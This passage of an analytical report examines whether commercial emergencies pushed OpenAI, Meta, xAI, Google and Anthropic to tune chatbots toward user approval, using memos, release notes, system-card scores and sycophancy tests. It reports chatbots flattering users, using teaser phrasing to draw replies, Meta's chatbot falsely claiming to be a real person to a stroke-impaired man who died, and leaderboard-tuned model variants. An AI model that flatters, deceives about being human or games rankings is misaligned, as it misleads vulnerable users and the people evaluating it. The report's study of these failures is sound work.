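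Altman also wrote in the memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena," as quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. A company can reach the top of LM Arena only by pleasing voters, and OpenAI had done so before with GPT-4o, after training on users' side-by-side choices. Staff therefore had a goal that the company already knew how to reach. Tangermann concluded that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant sycophancy. That conclusion goes beyond the published lines of the memo, and more accurate or better organized answers also win votes.

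Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, said in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026) that the order affected only the ChatGPT and product research teams, and that long-term research continued as before. Those teams, however, are probably the ones that decide how ChatGPT talks to people. One employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused, not panicked, and that the company had been getting distracted.

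### GPT-5.2, ten days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Journal had reported that some employees wanted to delay it and that the company was going ahead regardless. Simo told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, although the extra staff and attention had helped. These accounts are compatible, because a model can be in development for months and still be released before some employees think it is ready.

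Ten days is very little time to build a new reward into a large model, test it and release it to hundreds of millions of people. Whatever Altman meant by user signals, his memo probably had little effect on GPT-5.2's basic training, though it may have influenced the release date or some late adjustments. The employees wanted more time, which is evidence of haste, but no public account shows they were worried about flattery or any other safety problem.

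GPT-5.2 Instant kept the warmer tone of GPT-5.1, and a week later OpenAI gave users separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4o's remaining admirers still found the new model cold, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI was making the default tone friendlier while placing firmer limits on attachment, which suggests that it had not simply pursued user approval at the expense of safety.

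Less visibly, the same release stopped ChatGPT from automatically passing some hard questions from free users to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice". Free users now had to select the reasoning model themselves, which they had no reason to do if they didn't know a question was hard.

### The January model that came late

According to the Journal, Altman had promised to release another model in January with a better personality. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI planned to end the code red with a big product update late that month. The release notes list no new chat model for January, but they do list several changes to ChatGPT's manner before and after that deadline.

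| Date | Change that OpenAI announced | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 warmer, with small acknowledgments | After the revolt |
| November 12 | GPT-5.1 warmer and more conversational by default | After the October code orange |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Instant keeps the warmer tone | Code red |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, through a new system prompt | Code red |
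| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" | Code red |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats and "dead ends" | Code red |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers | After the code red |

During the code red, OpenAI made the model chattier in January, but less than three weeks later, in February, it made the tone more measured. Altman soon announced that the model had reached fifth place on Arena's text leaderboard, apparently with the February version. AIgazine, a technology site, put its score at 1,478, 40 points above the earlier GPT-5.2. On an Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes against the earlier model. If this was the February version, OpenAI gained support from voters while making the model calmer, though voters may have been rewarding another change in the update, which put the most important information first.

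When GPT-5.2 came out in December, the newsletter writer thezvi could not find it on the text leaderboard and doubted that it would do well there (*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*).

OpenAI's changes to response speed show the influence of user preferences more clearly. On January 10 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two of its settings, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut on February 3. OpenAI says it adjusts these settings through experiments that weigh answer quality against speed, but it published no measure of how the cuts affected accuracy. Altman's memo had asked for both faster answers and better use of user signals, and the cuts fit both requests. They have nothing to do with flattery, but users can notice a delay immediately and may miss a mistake, so their preferences alone are a poor guide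 to how long a model should think.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. The model fulfilled a promise to address needless refusals and "preachy" answers, which OpenAI had made in January when it announced GPT-4o's coming retirement. Thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI updated the model to cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". A teaser holds something back so that the user will write again. Rewarding a chatbot for getting replies, as Irvine and colleagues did with their companion chatbot, could easily produce such endings, but so could imitating the web, which is full of them. GPT-5 had already ended answers with offers of more help in OpenAI's own examples. OpenAI did not explain where the teasers came from, but it treated them as a fault.

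### One persona that OpenAI trained with a reward

Outsiders can't tell whether most of these changes came from a new prompt or new training. The January change is an exception, because OpenAI labeled it a system prompt update. Another is the models' habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* links this habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT style. OpenAI retired the style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

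GPT-5.5, a later model, started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy style, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is rare official confirmation that OpenAI trained a persona with a reward rather than only describing it in a prompt. It also suggests that such a reward can affect people who never chose the persona. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but if a reward for a friendly style also favored agreement, it could make the default model more sycophantic in the same way. Nobody has shown that this happened.

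### How the code red ended

The eight weeks would have ended in late January. On February 6 OpenAI told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report relayed by Business Today (2026). The February change of tone came four days later, too late to have caused that growth. GPT-5.2, the mid-December image generator and the January prompt all came earlier, but no public figures separate their effects. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it met the October goal of 5% more daily users.

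In an interview published on February 11, Simo still hoped that a new model would soon end the code red. By then OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, one of the projects Altman had postponed. The tests weakened Turley's August argument that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize the time people spent in ChatGPT because it earned its money from subscriptions.

The code red ended after the release of GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, according to later reporting by Heath. The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends 'code red' focus on ChatGPT* and Makwana's *OpenAI ends 'Code Red'; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again* (2026) both relay that reporting and give the length as nearly four months, but December 1 to March 5 is just over three.

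OpenAI twice postponed the erotic mode that Altman had announced in October, first from December to the first quarter of 2026 and then again in March, when a spokesperson said the company was giving priority to intelligence, personality and personalization. Later that month OpenAI shelved it indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, as the Financial Times reported and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounts. Their objections stopped a feature that would probably have pleased many users.

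### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the Journal's account by saying that it had limited the power of feedback signals and balances them with expert review. This is plausible, because the company had good reason after the April failure to limit the influence of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and by December it had tests that could show whether a model had become more sycophantic.

But the reply gives no numbers, so it is compatible with different decisions. Suppose, in the earlier example of the business plan, that OpenAI had given approval a weight of 0.7 before April and cut it to 0.3 afterwards. If it then raised the weight to 0.55 during the code red, it could truthfully say that it had limited the signal, since 0.55 is below 0.7. But the flattering answer would win again, because the weight would be above the tipping point of 0.5. Limiting one reward also does not restrict which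 candidate model the company releases.

Expert review has a similar weakness. The April update showed that it balances user signals only if the experts' objections can override them. No outsider has yet seen a case in which OpenAI's experts stopped a model that users preferred.

In the table below, "documented" means that OpenAI published the fact, an executive stated it on the record, or journalists quoted the document itself.

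| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI declared a code orange over sycophancy in spring 2025 | Reported by unnamed staff | The Journal |
| OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users although usage was growing | Documented | OpenAI; Turley, to Heath |
| OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August and GPT-5.1 warmer again in November | Documented | OpenAI |
| Turley set a goal of 5% more daily users and said the safer model wasn't connecting | Reported by unnamed staff | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
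| The October code orange made GPT-5.1 warmer | Inferred | Timing, though the warming began in August |
| Altman called for "better use of user signals" | Documented | Memo quoted by Schechner and colleagues |
| Altman wanted first place on LM Arena | Documented | Memo quoted by Tangermann |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.2 although some staff wanted a delay | Reported by unnamed staff | The Journal |
| OpenAI shortened thinking time because users preferred speed | Documented | OpenAI |
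| The code red ended after GPT-5.4 | Reported by unnamed staff | Heath's reporting, relayed by The Mainstream |
| OpenAI gave user approval more weight in training during the code red | Inferred | The memo's wording; no weights are public |
| OpenAI limited the power of feedback signals | Documented as OpenAI's statement, without figures | The Journal |

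## Did OpenAI's safety scores fall when it was under pressure?

OpenAI keeps its training weights secret, but it publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. If commercial emergencies led OpenAI to train its models to win approval in ways that harmed users, the models it released during or soon after those emergencies might score worse on tests of sycophancy, emotional reliance and responses to mental distress. The scores don't depend on leaked memos or unnamed employees, but they can't show why a model changed, and OpenAI writes the tests, runs them and decides what to publish.

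### How to read a safety score

Most of these scores use a measure that OpenAI calls `not_unsafe`. The company runs the model on a set of conversations, has another language model check the answers against its policies, and reports the share that break none of them. A score of 0.95 means 5% of the answers broke a policy. A poor answer can still pass. If a user writes that ChatGPT is their only friend, a thoughtful reply can pass, but so can a curt refusal or flattery too mild to break a policy.

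OpenAI builds the tests around prompts that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use. Hard prompts make differences between models visible, since nearly every model would score close to 1 on easy prompts, such as requests for recipes. But they can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each fail one prompt in ten, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0 and the new one about 0.9.

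Scores from different cards are often not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, warns that the company's policies, graders and test questions change over time. Scores can differ even under the same model name. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 on a test of medical help for clinicians in the August card, and 60.5 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a month later. OpenAI may have used a different version of Sol, or let it think for longer.

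OpenAI also uses the name "emotional reliance" for several different tests. In October 2025 it graded only the model's final answer in a conversation. It later added long simulated conversations in which every message counts toward the score, and a test with stricter rules for teenagers. It is therefore safest to compare models that OpenAI ran on the same test for the same system card. Even then, OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the version it launched.

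### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

Each row below compares two models within one card. For emotional reliance and mental health, higher scores are better.

| Card and test | Models compared | Sycophantic answers | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 14.5% → under 6% | – | – |
| October 2025, final answers | GPT-5, August 15 → October 3 | – | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
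| August 2026, long conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.987 → 0.965 | 0.984 → 0.996 |
| | GPT-5.5 Instant → May update | – | 0.965 → 0.988 | 0.996 → 0.981 |
| | May update → June update | – | 0.988 → 0.989 | 0.981 → 0.991 |
| | June update → GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.989 → 0.961 | 0.991 → 0.981 |
| | June update → GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.989 → 0.965 | 0.991 → 0.977 |
| September 2026, long conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | – | Improved | Improved |
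| | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | – | No significant change | No significant change |
| October 2026, under-18 test | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | – | 0.921 → 0.770 | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | – | 0.927 → 0.734 | – |

OpenAI listed "minimizing sycophancy" among GPT-5's advances, and the fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% supports that. But neither the October 2025 card nor the August 2026 card includes a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, as it did for the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025. The closest substitute available to outsiders is now the emotional reliance score, but a chatbot can endorse a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

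The largest gains in the table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the October 3 update with the warmer version of August 15. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, which OpenAI said reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. We can't tell whether the added warmth caused the August 15 version's score of 0.507, because OpenAI published no score on this test for the cooler version of August 7. OpenAI also built the test around its models' known failures, which lowered the starting score.

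The October 3 update scored slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of invented or false answers, rose from 49% to 52%. Better handling of distress does not guarantee better accuracy, so a company needs to measure both.

OpenAI deployed the update at the start of the month that Turley declared the code orange over competition. The safety team had described its work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June, so most of the improvement must have been under way before the code orange. The high October scores are therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI trains models during a commercial emergency.

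The scores in the table can't establish whether safety fell with the release of either GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, the models that followed the two autumn emergencies. The October 2025 addendum ends before those models, and the August 2026 comparison begins after them, with GPT-5.3 Instant. A direct test would compare GPT-5.1 with the October 3 version, and GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, using scores from those models' own cards.

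GPT-5.3 Instant offers some indirect evidence, because OpenAI released it during the code red and promoted it as a response to user feedback. Its emotional reliance score of 0.987 was almost as high as the best in the August 2026 card, but its score in long conversations about self-harm was 0.816, the lowest of the six versions. GPT-5.5 Instant, released after the code red, did little better at 0.839, so the weakness was not confined to the emergency. The comparison includes no earlier model, so it can't show whether GPT-5.3 had become worse. The scores also describe the latest version of GPT-5.3, which OpenAI updated after the code red to reduce its teasers.

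### The August 2026 drop

In the long-conversation test, a language model simulates a user and responds to ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI makes these simulated users realistic but adversarial, to expose problems that build up over many messages. The score is the share of ChatGPT's messages that comply with policy. The share that broke the emotional reliance policy rose from 1.1% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

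That difference can matter in a long conversation. If every reply carried the same independent risk, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 20% chance of at least one violation at the June rate, and a 55% chance at Sol's rate. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both chances lower. The test conversations were also designed to go wrong, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

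OpenAI called the two models "largely comparable" and identified only one statistically significant drop in this set of tests, from 0.967 to 0.901 for self-harm. The drop in the emotional reliance score may still reflect a real decline. With the equivalent of 200 independent messages per model, for example, the self-harm drop would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the emotional reliance drop would not. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations, so outsiders can't tell how large a drop the test could have missed.

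OpenAI said in its defense that online experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. This evidence is relevant because the prompts in the offline test are unusually hard, but a rare problem is difficult to find in ordinary traffic. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful response and a new model triples that rate. An experiment with 10,000 conversations per model would find about one harmful response from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million conversations per model, the counts would be about 100 and 300. OpenAI did not disclose how large its experiments were or how it identified bad responses. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

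Accuracy improved in the same release. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. One set consisted of conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, a use of user feedback that favors honesty. That set excludes mistakes users didn't notice, but the other two, on factual questions and on medical, legal and financial matters, don't depend on users' complaints. A model can become more accurate while its score for emotional reliance falls, so a company that published only one of these results could present the release as progress or as decline, depending on which it chose.

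### The October 2026 drop for teenagers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, reports the sharpest recent fall. On the under-18 test of emotional reliance, the new ChatGPT version of Sol scored 0.770, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734. The failure rate rose from 7.9% to 23.0% for Sol and from 7.3% to 26.6% for Luna. Even if OpenAI had used only 50 independent examples per model, drops this large in both models would be unlikely to arise by chance.

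Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported better scores for other versions with the same names. In an appendix to the GPT-6 card, GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six under-18 tests, including emotional reliance. Luna improved on five of the six, and its drop on the self-harm test was not significant. The October decline therefore probably didn't come from GPT-6 models in general. It may have come from how OpenAI prepared the versions that declined for chat, the stage at which a company would adjust warmth or the influence of user approval. Different test conditions could also explain part of the contrast, since OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra with its protections for teenagers in place.

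OpenAI explained the October scores in two ways. It said that the test overreacts to nicknames and that a separate filter protects teenagers.

For nicknames to explain the whole drop, about two-thirds of Sol's failures in October and nearly three-quarters of Luna's would have to be false alarms, assuming the August scores contained none. If OpenAI scored both generations in the same way, the test would also have penalized the older models for nicknames, so the explanation implies that nicknames had become more common in the conversations. That might be harmless, but more familiar language toward teenagers is also the kind of change a test of emotional reliance should detect. OpenAI could settle the question by having people regrade the flagged answers and publishing a corrected score. Outsiders can't do this without the prompts, the answers and the grading instructions.

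The filter is easier to check because researchers can open teen accounts and test the finished product. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had done so and found that the protections didn't work as marketed. The article came out on the same day as the October card, so the testers had probably used earlier models. Their result doesn't disprove OpenAI's explanation, but it is a reason to test the new versions before accepting the filter as sufficient.

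A filter can block a graphic description by examining one message, but it is less suited to preventing emotional reliance, which may grow through hundreds of messages that each look harmless. The extra protection also works only if ChatGPT correctly identifies the user as a teenager.

| OpenAI's explanation | What would test it | Can outsiders check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| No increase in bad responses in online experiments (August) | The number of conversations, the method for detecting bad responses, and results after launch | No |
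| The test overreacts to nicknames (October) | Human grading of the answers marked as failures | No |
| A separate filter protects teenagers (October) | Long conversations through teen accounts | Partly |

Luna's October score may already be out of date, because *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of published cards, includes a further update to GPT-6 Luna dated October 29.

### Did the falls coincide with emergencies?

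Emotional reliance scores fell at three releases in the table: GPT-5.5 Instant, the August 2026 update and the October 2026 update. No public report describes a code orange or code red at any of them. OpenAI also quickly reversed the first fall, bringing the score back up from 0.965 to 0.988 with the May update. Other scores also fell and recovered. On the hard prompts about gore, the score fell from 0.812 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.604 for GPT-5.5 Instant, then rose to 0.797 with the May update.

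Drops at ordinary releases make it harder to blame emergencies, even if GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also scored worse than the models before them. Counting the September models as one release, there are six ordinary releases in 2026 with a comparison for emotional reliance, and the score fell at three of them. Add the two autumn releases and suppose that both fell. There would then be five falls among eight releases. If emergencies made no difference and the falls were spread at random, the chance that both emergency releases would be among the five is

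(5 × 4) / (8 × 7) ≈ 36%

That would be no surprise. If none of the ordinary releases had fallen, the same calculation would give (2 × 1) / (8 × 7), or about 4%, and a link would look much more likely. Counting only the October fall among the ordinary releases would give about 11%, which is still weak evidence. The calculation is crude because it treats releases as independent and counts a drop of three points the same as a drop of fifteen. With only two emergency releases, the direction of the scores could be convincing evidence only if nearly all the other releases moved the opposite way.

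Comparing models by release date may also miss the code red's effects, because a change in rewards may not reach users for months and the next model can inherit it. The code red could therefore have affected models that OpenAI released long after it ended. It could also have drawn staff away from safety work without affecting the tests that the company already used to approve releases. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests can miss harmful behavior.

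OpenAI was also trying to win and keep users in August and October 2026, so those releases are not a control group free of commercial pressure. The falls in safety scores at those releases are evidence against the idea that safety slips only during declared emergencies. They are equally compatible with a steadier pressure to please users, unintended side effects of training, or noise in small tests.

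## Have other AI companies made the same trade?

If ordinary competition is enough to push a chatbot toward flattery, OpenAI's rivals' chatbots should show signs of it too. The companies earn money in different ways, so comparing them may also show whether the business model matters.

### Meta's leaderboard model

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek's rise alarmed the American industry. In its launch message, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta compared one of the models, Maverick, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3. It also advertised a score of 1417 on LM Arena for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download.

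In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LM Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Maverick on their site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the contests it took part in. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. One reader of Zvi's newsletter complained that it was hard to find an answer that didn't open by praising the question, a claim anyone can check against the published contests. LM Arena ranked the ordinary Maverick below several older models, including GPT-4o.

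*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted as many as 27 private Meta variants on the site in a single month before the launch. Picking the highest-scoring of so many variants inflates the score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good variants each got a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the luckiest one would look about 20 points better than it is. If the variants do differ, the choice also favors whatever voters like, including length and compliments.

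Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LM Arena did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was leaving Meta after more than a decade, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said Zuckerberg was so upset that he sidelined the whole generative AI organization.

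Meta was willing to optimize for approval to win a ranking. This made its advertising less honest, but people who downloaded Llama 4 did not get the variant that voters liked. OpenAI's case is more serious in this respect because GPT-4o topped the leaderboard and was also the model that ChatGPT's users talked to.

Meta did plan a role for user approval in its own chatbot, though. Han and colleagues tested their reward model for heart reactions on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to win hearts. Its scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in real users' reactions. The team suggested using the score to block the release of any version that users would like less, alongside checks on factuality and safety, because the score mainly reflects a positive tone. They had also tried to filter out feedback that penalized proper refusals, but this helped only slightly, so they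 left most of that feedback in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### Meta's companion chatbots

The evidence about Meta's companion chatbots is stronger because it includes internal documents. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) begins with a 2023 hacker conference where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with them for being too cautious. Meta loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. In the fall of 2024, Zuckerberg again complained about strict limits on the chatbots. Employees recalled him saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this."

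Zuckerberg feared missing a new market, which is different from facing a commercial emergency over lost users. Chatbots were not yet very popular with Meta's three billion users, so the company had few chatbot users to lose.

Staff warned that the new rules would let minors engage in sexual role-play. When the Journal began its tests in January 2025, Meta's chatbot engaged in it even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but it stopped minors' accounts from using its main chatbot for sexual role-play.

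*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes Meta's internal standards for what its chatbots may do. The standards run to more than 200 pages and guide the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's AI products. They allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is usually treated with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages about children and called them erroneous, but kept the permission to give false information.

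The standards did not stop chatbots from claiming to be real people either. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had declined after a stroke, repeatedly asked a Meta character called "Big sis Billie" whether she was real. The chatbot told him that she was and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city, and died of his injuries. Meta declined to comment on his death. His daughter thought a more honest answer would probably have deterred him from going, though nobody can know.

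Outsiders have to infer a change in OpenAI's training from the wording of a memo, whereas Meta's written rules for the people who train its chatbots were explicitly permissive. It remains uncertain how far the wish for engagement explains those rules, though current and former employees told Horwitz that they reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement, and the Journal's sources gave a similar account.

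Documents that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against Meta support part of that account. Aaj News published a Reuters report on them, *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026). According to a meeting summary from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship". The next month, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

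Other evidence favors Zuckerberg. One employee said he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. In late 2024 he approved a ban on teen accounts using characters that other users had created. He wrote none of the filed documents himself, and Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking.

At the trial, the state presented Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots had a failure rate of nearly 70% at protecting minors from sexual exploitation, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a news report from the proceedings. If the testers were trying to provoke failures, as is usual, the rate in ordinary conversations would be lower. Meta had removed teenagers' access to its companion characters in January 2026, pending a new version.

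### xAI's more personable Grok

The closest parallel to OpenAI's April update is at xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and, in meeting after meeting, championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measures the time people spend talking with the chatbot. Former employees told the Post that xAI had rolled back its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings.

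When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, with other AI models as judges, to improve the model's "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment". It had quietly given early versions to a growing share of users in the first two weeks of the month. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* reports that people preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic.

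xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares the two versions of the new model with Grok 4. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 43% | 49% | 46% |

In the sycophancy test, from Sharma and colleagues, the user hints at a wrong answer. The honesty test, MASK, uses 1,000 questions to count how often a model with a reason to lie contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

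The rise in sycophancy is large. Grok 4.1 Thinking is the fairer comparison with Grok 4 because both reason before they answer, and its sycophancy rate was nearly three times as high. The honesty results are weaker. With 1,000 independent questions per model, chance alone would rarely produce the Thinking version's six-point rise, but it could easily produce the Non-Thinking version's three-point rise.

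xAI wrote in the same card that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic had worked. This is compatible with the higher score. Suppose training for personality had raised the rate from 7% to 30%, and training against sycophancy had then brought it down to 19%. The countermeasure would have worked, and users would still have got a more sycophantic model. That arithmetic is invented, however, and the published scores can't show which part of the training caused the rise. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt it uses in the live product, so the prompt may have contributed as well.

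Not every risk increased. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, Grok 4 won 13% of the time and Grok 4.1 never won, so a model can become more willing to agree with people without becoming better at manipulating them.

xAI described its safety tests as pre-deployment testing, so it presumably had the sycophancy score before the full release. The result resembles OpenAI's experience with HH, in that users preferred a model that was worse at telling them they were wrong. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, whereas xAI ran one, published the bad result and released the model anyway. Its announcement nevertheless promised that Grok 4.1 had fully kept the "reliability of its predecessors".

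The Post's account of Musk's metric gives xAI a motive, and the card shows how the model behaved. The link between the two is an inference, because xAI says it trained the model with human feedback, checkable answers and AI judges, but doesn't mention a reward for time spent.

xAI's pursuit of engagement is easier to see in its companion characters. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* reports that xAI's instructions for one of them, Ani, described the character as "codependent", and that Ani's release in July 2025 increased both use of Grok and premium subscriptions to X, Musk's social network. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment Grok* (2026) found that the companions had relationship levels, push notifications and "streaks" that unlocked special clothing. These features don't require any change to the model's training.

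By April 2026 xAI was describing a more direct safeguard. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that another model judges how severe an undesirable behavior is and that training lowers the reward accordingly. The card lists sycophancy among the harmful tendencies xAI assesses. Like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, this safeguard protects honesty within the reward itself and works only if the judge detects the flattery. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, still includes a section on sycophancy in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

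### Google's place on the leaderboard

Google has also competed for LM Arena's votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon among the companies that benefited most from private testing. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the site's test prompts and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Those prompts are valuable for training. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The result shows what a company could gain by training on such data, but it isn't evidence that Google trained Gemini this way.

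When Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most sycophantic. Even together with the private leaderboard tests, this result doesn't show that Google gave up honesty for approval, because the flattery could come from user feedback, paid raters or an AI judge. To show such a trade, one would need scores from before and after a change of persona, as with Grok 4.1, or an account of the rewards that shaped Gemini's manner.

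Google was more cautious than Meta about companion chatbots. In April 2025 the Journal reported that Meta allowed adults to engage in romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school aged, and contrasted this with the policies of the free versions of Gemini and ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's test of its own flattery

Anthropic says it wants Claude to speak like a frank and brilliant friend, without flattering people or encouraging "excessive engagement". For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

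Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% = 3%, out of 9%). Often Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In other cases it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness at their request.

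Anthropic found that people pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. But the extra pushback accounts for little of Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. At these average rates, six points more pushback would raise that rate by only about half a percentage point. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as people telling one-sided stories, or from pushback having a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships.

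Anthropic then created fictional relationship conversations that contained the same kinds of pressure. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The company cautioned that it couldn't attribute the improvement to the new data because it had changed many things between the models. Claude models also did the grading, so they could have missed flattery they all fail to recognize.

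The test conversations came from people who had shared them with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI used such clicks as a training reward in April 2025. For this test, Anthropic used the clicks to find conversations where Claude had failed, then judged the answers by a different standard. A company can therefore learn from user feedback without training its model to get more positive feedback.

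Anthropic sells to businesses and software developers as well as consumers, so its revenue depends less on how long people chat. Yet a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships were sycophantic. A chatbot can flatter people even if it isn't trained to increase engagement, because ordinary human feedback favors agreement. Anthropic's record is evidence that a company will look for sycophancy and try to reduce it when it has less to gain from holding users' attention. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do if consumers were leaving because they found Claude too critical.

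The 9% can't be set against Grok's 19%, either. Anthropic graded advice in real conversations, while xAI asked factual questions with a misleading hint.

### Who pays for the chatbot?

The main ways of making money from a chatbot reward different things.

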